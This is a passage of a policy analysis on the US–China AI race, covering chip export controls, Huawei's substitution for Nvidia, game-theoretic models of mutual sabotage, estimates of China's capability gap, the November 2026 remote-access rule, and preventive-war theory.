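Before the American export ban, Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, Jensen Huang said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it had 34 percent and Huawei 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

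AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the shipments behind those shares. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent in a year to 678,000 chips, a drop of roughly 530,000. Shipments in the category that covers Huawei and the other big Chinese designers rose about 80 percent to 1.016 million, a gain of roughly 450,000, which by count replaced most of what Nvidia lost.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, credits American sanctions with pushing his company into self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, reports that Ren asked the New York Times to thank the president for him, and that Huawei now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development.

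Customers also make Huawei's product better. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed the weak points. Export controls send Chinese labs' work to Huawei's Ascend chips, which could start the same process there. Huawei still has a long way to go. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the teams never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that domestic chips had passed half of sales but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

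Chip counts overstate how well Huawei's output substitutes for Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that the 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The average Huawei chip therefore has about 59 percent of the computing power of an H100, which first shipped in 2022, and about 15 percent of that of an average new Nvidia chip. These figures reflect theoretical performance, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

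Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 will use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in, and the other 750,000 will use slower memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

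The controls would backfire completely only if substitution left China with more computing power than it would have had by importing freely. That seems a long way off. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Huawei, using only Chinese memory, about 1 million. Just a tenth of Nvidia's output would therefore have given China about ten times as much computing power as all of Huawei's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030, so an industry that the controls helped to create might outgrow the lost imports sometime in the 2030s. People who share Amodei's view that the critical period will come by 2030 can accept that risk, but it is a much greater concern for anyone who expects the contest to last for decades.

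Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to pursue self-reliance anyway. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of RAND, who expects Chinese governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if the wider economy struggles. Later events fit his view. Beijing was already steering buyers toward domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, so China's own government now provides some of the protection for Huawei.

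But Beijing's ambitions alone had hardly reduced Nvidia's sales while Chinese companies could still buy what they liked. The controls probably changed those companies' behavior more than the government's goals. They may also have made the change hard to undo, because a company that has been cut off once has a reason to keep a domestic supplier even after the ban ends.

The substitution argument works best against a ban on finished chips. Washington also restricts the machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers need. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, until after 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes from the two companies' own plans that Huawei is falling further behind because of the controls. A protected market gives Huawei plenty of customers, but Huawei can't serve them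 all without the equipment.

### When both sides sabotage each other

A state that sabotages its rival's AI program has to expect the same in return. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models this for the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither did. The payoffs below are an illustration rather than Root's own numbers:

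| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 5 |
| **US sabotages** | US 5, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 3 from restraint. If China sabotages, it gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from restraint. Sabotage is better for each country whatever the other does, so each gets 1 when each could have had 3. In Root's version, cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is still the dominant outcome.

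Playing such a game repeatedly can make cooperation easier, because a player that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation for good. With these payoffs, restraint can last if the chance that the contest continues for another round is at least:

(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 50 percent

Root nevertheless finds that repeated play makes competition worse on the way to AGI, as do preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs. In the illustration, a wonder weapon could do this by raising the payoff from one-sided sabotage from 5 to 10, which would raise the required chance of another round to 78 percent. A weapon that might end the contest would also make another round less likely.

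These results depend heavily on how much a state gains by being the only saboteur. If that payoff is 2 instead of 5, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are both stable. With these payoffs, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses the same payoffs to illustrate a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly distinguishes building nuclear weapons, which may be a prisoner's dilemma, from using them, which is a stag hunt under a few assumptions.

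A sole saboteur might gain that little if winning the race meant a high chance of losing control of AI. In the last version of the model, Root adds shared dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Treating the two countries as equals may also exaggerate how much China would gain from sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely, let Americans do the expensive research, and put the results to use faster. A country with that plan would rather spy on American labs than sabotage them. If Gan is right that a follower gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries, sabotaging American labs would also slow China's own program.

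People who care most about safety would put different numbers in the table. Root's opening model includes growth, so a later AGI counts as a loss. In the month-24 example, mutual delay produced an extra year. Someone who wants that year might prefer mutual sabotage to an undisturbed race, though an agreement to slow down would give them the same year with less risk of escalation.

### Programs that are harder to watch

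Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into protecting the project, threatening to punish the attacker, and reassuring the rival so it has less reason to attack. A country that expects sabotage is likely to start with protection. It can conceal its data centers, build decoys, harden its software, screen its staff and keep spare capacity. These measures cost money and slow research, which adds to the delay. They also leave the saboteur knowing less about its rival.

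The benefit of a longer delay can be lost if the government becomes less certain how far behind its rival is. Suppose American intelligence can tell that China is between 5 and 7 months behind, so a cautious government can count on a lead of 5 months. A sabotage campaign then adds 6 months to the true gap, but China hides its program, and the estimate widens to 4 to 20 months. The real lead has doubled from about 6 months to 12, but the lead the government can count on for safety work has shrunk from 5 months to 4.

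Concealment also makes agreements harder to reach, and AI is already difficult to regulate by treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look much alike and are closely intertwined. To check a limit, inspectors would have to see so much that they might expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. A government that has just found foreign malware in its data centers will be even less willing to let inspectors in.

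Sarah Kreps makes a broader argument against delay. She thinks the main danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it shortens that period. A measure that slows the rival and makes it more secretive would have the opposite effect. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. They could both be right, in which case a slowdown helps only if each side can still see what the other is doing.

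Export controls encourage a narrower kind of hiding. A Chinese lab that buys smuggled chips or rents computing power through a front company has to conceal the source, but it can still publish its models. The November 2026 rule may make this worse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China. American officials can regulate those data centers and question their owners. If Moonshot moves its work to Huawei chips in China, officials will have fewer ways to find out what it is doing.

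The largest data centers are hard to hide, however, and splitting chips among many small sites makes it harder to train a single large model. A rival can probably hide what its AI can do, and how close it is to the next breakthrough, more easily than it can hide how many chips it has.

### How an attack looks to its target

Mueller points out that a country deciding whether to attack weighs war against the situation it already faces. In 1941, Japan's leaders were desperate enough to start a disastrous war. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate, and Mueller warns that open attacks on a rival's military-related AI would encourage the belief that the attacker is a threat, or is even preparing for war. Sabotage meant to prevent a dangerous shift in power could then lead the rival to conclude that it has to act before the shift is complete.

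How much harm this does depends on what the rival already believes. In the stag hunt, a country holds back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. An attack that cuts China's estimate of the chance that America will hold back from 60 percent to 40 changes China's best choice, but one that cuts it from 20 percent to 10 does not. Mueller concedes that reputations change slowly and that American restraint might not make China much less suspicious. Someone who thinks Beijing already expects the worst will therefore see less harm in confirming its fears.

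A saboteur can try to avoid the problem by staying hidden, but Mueller observes that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may also achieve less, so the saboteur often has to choose between a longer delay and a lower risk of exposure. He advises governments not to try clandestine attacks on a serious adversary unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences if it is discovered. The political scientist Peter Schram finds that a better ability to slow a rival can also embolden that rival.

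Mueller's warning is mainly about sabotage. His definition of preventive attack is broader than Levy's and can include cyberattacks, assassinations and psychological warfare. He leaves out the tools of normal peaceful competition, which would usually include export controls.

The arguments governments make for controls may still frighten a rival. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell AI's military potential to a rival that is nervous about it. An official who defends a chip ban by saying that the winner will dominate the world is telling Beijing what it stands to lose. AI companies make such claims too, often with investors in mind, and Mueller thinks Washington has relatively little influence over what they say.

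### What the measures cost the state that uses them

The clearest cost of export controls is lost sales. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, who was then running the company, didn't explain why. Beijing has also been blocking Nvidia imports, so American policy may not be responsible for the whole loss.

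The lost sales are fairly small for Nvidia. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a leading Nvidia chip, the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will make in 2026 would bring in about $59 billion a quarter, and the lost $2.4 billion is around 4 percent of that. High-bandwidth memory is also so scarce that Nvidia is cutting the amount in next year's flagship chip. While the shortage lasts, a chip that doesn't go to China frees up parts for one that Nvidia can sell elsewhere. The cost will grow if supply catches up with demand and Chinese customers have moved to Huawei permanently.

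Enforcement adds to the cost of chip controls and has not kept all restricted chips out of China. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on Huang's testimony to Congress after Nvidia reinstated him, estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Huang testified that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. When smugglers get chips into China, Washington loses part of the delay it wanted but still has to pay for investigators and deal with diplomatic friction.

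Other countries also bear some of the cost. Parekh reports that Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, and existing data centers in the region have 90 days to get a license for their Chinese customers. Governments whose countries lose business because of an American rule may be less willing to help enforce the next one.

Sabotage avoids these commercial losses, but a country that uses it has to prepare for retaliation. Mueller notes that the country would have to pay for most of its defenses in advance, and that protecting only some of its AI projects may achieve little because an attacker can target the weak points. Most American AI projects belong to private companies, which may resist security measures that slow them down.

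### Riding out the race

Some skeptics would rather prepare for a rival's progress than try to delay it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They take the idea from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is meant to avert disaster whichever country reaches AGI first, rather than to win or slow the race.

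Backup data centers help against accidents and terrorists as well as against China, and most of them don't threaten China. Better methods for tracing cyberattacks, which Mueller considers desirable under any strategy, would make covert sabotage less tempting. Resilience can also extend well beyond data centers. RAND compares it to civil defense and to preparations for terrorism after September 11, with roles for individuals, companies and local governments as well as the federal government.

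But Rideout gives up the extra lead that delay could provide, and the time for safety work that lead might allow. It also assumes that defenses can keep up. If China reached AGI first and turned it into a decisive strategic advantage within months, the United States might not have time to build the defenses it needed. A more resilient country could contain some of the damage from an AI that escaped human control, but resilience would do little to make developers more careful.

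Mazarr proposes a related strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward, because peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack and not on a standing threat to strike first. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. His alternative has four parts:

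- The United States and China make formal commitments not to preempt each other's AI progress, and show restraint in using their new capabilities.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and builds ways to detect misuse or loss of control.
- The United States keeps investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind.
- It hides, disperses and hardens its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

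Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will come in many small steps, unevenly across fields. No country would then gain total dominance in a single moment, and its rival would have time to respond. If AI research sped up abruptly, a country that had promised not to interfere would have to break its word or accept whatever its rival did with the lead. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but sees them as a base for further confidence-building steps.

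A state that made this commitment would lose the bargaining leverage that the threat of sabotage is meant to provide under MAIM. It could keep its export controls, since Mazarr's proposed commitment covers only preemption, but they would probably make the reassurance less convincing to China.

Mazarr's second and fourth parts would conflict if China copied the fourth, because the more China hid and dispersed its data centers, the less American intelligence could learn about them. The two countries could reduce this problem by hardening and duplicating their data centers in plain view. Rivals could then still count the data centers, but an attacker would also know where they are.

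## How far behind the rival is, and how much of that the measures caused

All of these views depend on how much the measures delayed the rival, which nobody can observe directly. Analysts can compare Chinese models with American ones, but not with the models that Chinese companies would have built if Washington had never restricted chips.

### Estimates of the gap

Chinese models trail American ones by a few weeks to most of a year, depending on who measures and how. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

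In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), after placing K3 on the ECI and on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Stanford's 2026 AI Index and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, give the gap in scores rather than time.

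| Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Chinese models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in government tests (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| 2026 | Leaderboard scores (Stanford) | 2.7% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
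| October 2026 | Performance of top models (China Daily) | about 3% |

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March 2026. CAISI's private tests put it closer to GPT-5, from August 2025, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek's description implies a gap of less than two months, while CAISI's tests imply eight. A developer can prepare its model for public tests more easily than for private ones. But CAISI is part of a government that is trying to hold China back, and The Decoder suspects it has a political agenda. CAISI also found that the gap was widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady.

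The choice of subjects can matter as much as who sets the tests. Kimi K3 came first at designing web pages, but in difficult mathematics it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Of the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, 24 covered vision or work as an agent, and none covered hacking or biology. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its index to agents and short coding problems, which probably helps explain why K3 looks so close on that index. CAISI's preliminary results on K3's hacking ability come from only one benchmark, with 41 tasks.

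The measured gap also depends on timing, and is smaller just after a Chinese release than just before it. K3 appeared 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released several new models, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported.

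The gap between released models is misleading because labs also have unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before selected partners did. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, so their actual lead could be another month longer.

Most of the estimates in months measure how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. A government that wants to know how long its present lead will last needs a forecast of when China will match the newest American model. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.AI, another Chinese developer, would each match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April launch. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months. Such forecasts are more uncertain than backward-looking estimates,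 but they are more relevant to a country deciding whether it has time to slow down.

A gap in scores is harder to interpret than a gap in months. Suppose the best American model has 1,500 points on a leaderboard that works like chess ratings, and the best Chinese model has 2.7 percent less, or about 1,460. People comparing their answers would prefer the American model's about 56 percent of the time. If Chinese ratings rise by 100 points a year, China needs about five months to reach 1,500, but if they rise by 200, it needs less than two and a half. Even on the ECI, the same number of points doesn't always represent the same number of months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models had trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points on average. It compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

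### The missing comparison

The size of the gap alone doesn't show how long a delay the measures caused. Suppose China is seven months behind. If it would be five months behind with no limits on what it could buy, the measures have delayed it by two months. If it would be three months ahead, they have delayed it by ten.

Morrison Foerster dates the expansion of American chip controls to October 2022, and Epoch AI's average starts in 2023, so there is no earlier period to use as a baseline. Since then the gap may have narrowed. A British institute estimated that open models, many of the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This doesn't show that the controls were weak, because the gap might have closed faster without them.

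Europe offers a rough comparison, since its companies can buy American chips. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 135 on the ECI, a week after Alibaba released one that scored about 139. The margins of error overlap, but Mistral's freedom to buy chips clearly hadn't put it ahead of China. Europe is a poor stand-in for a determined rival, though, because as scaling01 observes, it has the money and talent to compete but has shown little interest in doing so. A better comparison might be Google, which is determined and has enormous computing power but was still behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in July. Some of China's lag could therefore come from ordinary differences between companies.

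The earlier formula for export controls gives a rough upper limit on their effect. It gave a 13-month delay for a rival held to a tenth of its normal compute, nearly twice the average gap of seven months. At the same rate of growth, a seven-month delay corresponds to having about 30 percent of the normal supply. So unless China would have been ahead without the controls, they are delaying it by no more than the formula predicts for a 70 percent cut in compute. Either China is less short of compute than the tenfold example assumes, or copying makes up for much of the shortage.

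### Ways around the controls

Much of China's computing power reaches it despite the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplies a quarter. If both shares refer to the same total, the two routes provide more than half. The totals may differ, because analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to count a chip rented in Malaysia as part of China's compute.

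By the same formula, losing the rented quarter would delay China by less than two months, and losing both routes by about five. If algorithms stopped improving and only the number of chips grew, the delays would be roughly four and 11 months. Smuggled chips already in China would stay there, so better enforcement would take longer to have this effect than the formula implies.

Washington has also approved the legal sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to the same commentary, although approval doesn't guarantee delivery. The gap that analysts measure today therefore results from leaky and changeable controls, and strict ones might produce a larger gap.

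Distillation saves both research and compute. An American model can answer a hard question once, and a Chinese team can use the answer to train many models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. The case comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation doesn't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the model trained on its answers still needs advanced chips.

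Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since the official's view supports a crackdown and the developers would like credit for their own work. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index sometime between August and October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain that, but so could training for highly visible tests or the fact that catching up is easier than leading.

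### The restrictions of November 2026

The Commerce Department's new rule addresses the rental route. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department describes its aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on chips. The announcement gives no estimate of how much delay it expects. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general.)

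The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is not a complete ban, because officials will decide license applications case by case. It also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. For data centers that already serve large Chinese customers, the 90-day deadline falls around February 17, 2027, and those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions".

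The requirement also applies only above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. Operators have to add up the chips in data centers that work together as one. A cluster that size is far too small to train a leading model, but Barnett's catalog suggests that researchers could test many new ideas on it.

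A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" that a data center will serve such customers, although the rule also covers a data center that starts serving them later. Critics want the law to cover renting itself. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do that in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not passed it.

American companies have also been acting against distillation, and their safeguards may already be slowing Chinese developers. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the compute rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The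 News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek's flagship as stalled.

A developer's own schedule may be the best available substitute for the missing comparison, since it shows when the company expected to finish without the new obstacles. If GLM-5.5 appears in the first quarter, Z.AI will have missed its schedule by two to four months. But large AI projects often run late for other reasons, and the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size. If that's true, the delay to GLM-5.5 will set China back by less than the full length of the delay.

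Moonshot expects a larger effect. It usually puts out a major release every six months, and thinks the wait could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose its next major model would have come out in January 2027, five months behind the American frontier. If the same model came out in July instead, it would be 11 months behind. However, the rule doesn't cut off all overseas computing, so Moonshot's estimate doesn't yet apply.

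Ahmed's late-November forecast of a gap of up to nine months is plausible. Adding Z.AI's slip to K3's gap of about five months gives seven to nine months, if no other Chinese company releases a better model in the meantime. But nine months would be only slightly more than the eight CAISI measured in April, and well within the range Epoch AI has seen since 2023. In July, before the rule existed, Moonshot and Z.AI were already on trend to take nearly nine months to match Mythos Preview. A nine-month gap in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the November restrictions had worked.

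### When the answer might come

Those July projections show roughly where Chinese progress was heading before the new restrictions. The trends for Moonshot and Z.AI reached Mythos Preview's level in the last days of December 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a whole reached it on March 7, 2027, with a 90 percent confidence band ending on June 18. If no Chinese model reaches that level by June 18, something has probably slowed China down.

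The time China takes to match a fixed target like Mythos Preview is a fairer measure than the current gap. If American labs speed up because AI does more of their research, the gap will grow even if Chinese progress doesn't slow. But a lasting lead depends on that kind of growth, so it also helps to measure how long China takes to match a later American model. The cutoffs below are rough judgments.

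| A Chinese model matches Mythos Preview (April 2026) | A Chinese model matches the best American models of November 2026 | View that this would favor |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2027, within about 11 months | By June 2027, within about 7 months | Delay buys little |
| After mid-June 2027, about 15 months later | Around February 2028, about 15 months later | Delay buys time for safety work |
| After mid-June 2027, about 15 months later | After mid-2028, at least 20 months later | Delay buys a lasting lead |

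In the middle row, China stays a fixed distance behind, as the formula predicts for a steady shortage of compute. The leader can use some of the lead for caution, but has no reason to expect the lead to grow. In the last row, China needs longer to match each new American model, as Amodei's feedback argument predicts. Both rows would be consistent with the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. A result between March and mid-June 2027 would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

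The bargaining view needs a different test, because it depends on what Beijing would give up for access to chips. The trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, before the licensing deadline for data centers and before most of the models that could reveal a slowdown are due, so negotiators will have to bargain over the delay they expect. If China offers nothing for licenses even after its flagship models have been delayed by several months, that would be evidence against the view that delay gives Washington leverage.

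Even a clear miss would leave the cause uncertain, because a failed training run or a change in Beijing's own rules could also slow Chinese companies. The ECI also changes as Epoch AI adds results. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between two versions of the data, although the model had not changed. At Z.AI's recent pace, that difference equals more than a month of progress. Mythos Preview's score of about 161 was converted from Anthropic's version of the index and has a range of 158 to 166. Comparisons based on these dates should use the same version of the index for both countries' models.

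If distillation has been the main source of Chinese progress, a slowdown should appear before the compute rule has had time to take effect. Z.AI's missed November date is a small early sign of this. A slowdown that begins after the February deadline, mainly among companies that rented chips abroad, would suggest that compute mattered more.

### What a gap between models leaves out

A gap in months compares the countries' best models, but not how much work each country can do with them. By scaling01's figure, the length of software task that AI can handle doubles about every four months, so a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. If the United States also had ten times as many chips as its rival, and its model needed half as much computation per task, it could do 20 times as many tasks at once. That could matter more than the difference between the best models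 if AI systems are doing the research.

scaling01 thinks the usual estimates understate the American lead for this reason. Kimi K3 uses more computation to reason than comparable American models do, and newer chips can run more copies and run them faster. Total compute and the number of running copies may therefore be better measures of what the controls achieve. The November rule covers computing power for running models as well as for training them, so it could reduce the number of copies even if it barely delays China's best model.

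Open release gets around part of this limit. Because anyone can download K3, companies outside China can run it on their own chips, including American ones. Those copies can spread Chinese AI through the world economy without using China's compute, though they don't do research for Moonshot.

At home, China may also be getting more use out of weaker models. *The China syndrome* commentary argues that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheap enough for factories, which often need a small model that does one job well. Suppose a third of Chinese factories use a year-old model and a tenth of American factories use the newest one. If the newer model saves twice as much per factory, and the two countries' industries are the same size, China still saves more in total. A longer delay at the frontier would do little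 to change that, because the factories already have their models.

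## Whether an eroding lead brings back the case for preventive war

If American measures lengthen the lead over China without making it permanent, American leaders will eventually face the same position as Levy's declining state. Some political scientists think that slowing the rival removes the reason to attack it, because a smaller threat leaves more room for a deal. Others find that slow decline can lead to war just as sudden decline can, and that a state may attack early if it expects its measures to stop working.

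### Slowing a rise instead of fighting it

Peter Schram calls limited conflict that weakens a rising state "hassling". In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) shows that it can prevent war. It can also start one if a mistake escalates, which is why officials and scholars have tended to see such operations as dangerous.

His argument starts from the commitment problem. In the standard model, a single sudden shift in the odds of winning causes war when it is larger than roughly the combined cost of fighting. Suppose a war would cost each side 5 percent of what they are contesting, or 10 percent combined. If the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 80 to 65 percent, no deal will hold. If hassling limits the fall to 72 percent, a deal that leaves both states better off than war becomes possible.

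Schram's three cases are Israel's attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The last two ended in full invasions, and Russia's came a year after the article appeared. The earlier operations may have postponed these wars, but they didn't prevent them.

Hassling overlaps only partly with measures short of war. It includes limited airstrikes, which count as war under Levy's distinction. *When Deterrence Fails* (2020), a companion paper by Schram, defines hassling as requiring military means, so export controls don't count. But the paper notes that sanctions and containment can work in a similar way, and cites McCormack and Pascoe (2017) for the result on sanctions.

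*Hassling as Money Burning* offers another reason why low-level conflict might keep the peace. If the hassling would continue even after a major war, winning would be worth less, and a state would have less reason to attack. For example, if hassling would waste a tenth of the prize, a state with an 80 percent chance of victory would expect 72 percent of the prize's full value instead of 80 percent, before counting its losses in the war. This argument seems to fit border conflicts and insurgencies better than AI, because a victorious America would presumably lift its own chip controls.

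Containment might also help a state learn what its rival wants. A hostile rival has good reason to behave well until it is strong, so good behavior is weak evidence that it is friendly. In the model from *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019), limited containment makes pretending less worthwhile because the declining state no longer rewards good behavior with complete trust. Suppose half of all rising states are hostile and 90 percent of the hostile ones pretend to be friendly. A rival that behaves well is then 47 percent likely to be hostile. If containment means only 20 percent of hostile states pretend, that likelihood falls to 17 percent.

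In Yoder's model, what the declining state learns from containment reassures it enough to prevent war, even when power shifts a great deal. War is rational only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. A government in Washington or Beijing that has already concluded this about the other won't learn much from containment, and would care mainly about how fast its advantage is shrinking.

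### How a slow decline can cause war

The political scientist Colin Krainin, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), extended the standard model to shifts that go on for many periods. He found that a slow, persistent decline can cause war even when no single step is large enough to do so, and that the war may come after a delay. War follows if, for some number of periods *n*:

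*p*(now) − *c* > (1 − *d*^*n*) + *d*^*n* × (*p*(after *n*) + *c*)

The two states are dividing something worth 1 in total. The declining state wins a war with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting. The discount factor *d* measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The left side of the formula is what the declining state gets by attacking now. The right side is the most it could get from peace, which is everything for *n* periods and then whatever remains after the rival, stronger by then, receives enough not to fight. If even that is worth less than war, no peaceful arrangement can last *n* periods.

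Suppose *c* is 0.05, *d* is 0.98, and the declining state starts with an 80 percent chance of winning.

| Fall in the chance of winning | Periods ahead (*n*) | Chance of winning by then | Value of attacking now | Most that peace could give | War? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 a period | 1 | 0.77 | 0.750 | 0.824 | Not for this *n* |
| 0.03 a period | 5 | 0.65 | 0.750 | 0.729 | Yes |
| 0.03 a period | 10 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.632 | Yes |
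| 0.01 a period, for good | 35 | 0.45 | 0.750 | 0.753 | No, for any *n* |
| 0.01 for ten periods, then 0.03 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.750 | 0.633 | Yes |

A single fall of 0.03 is too small to cause a war, but the prospect of five such falls is enough. If hassling or export controls permanently reduce the fall to 0.01 a period, the condition for war is never met, as Schram would hope. But at the point where the case for war is strongest, which the table shows, peace is better than war by only 0.003. Even a fall of 0.011 a period would lead to war.

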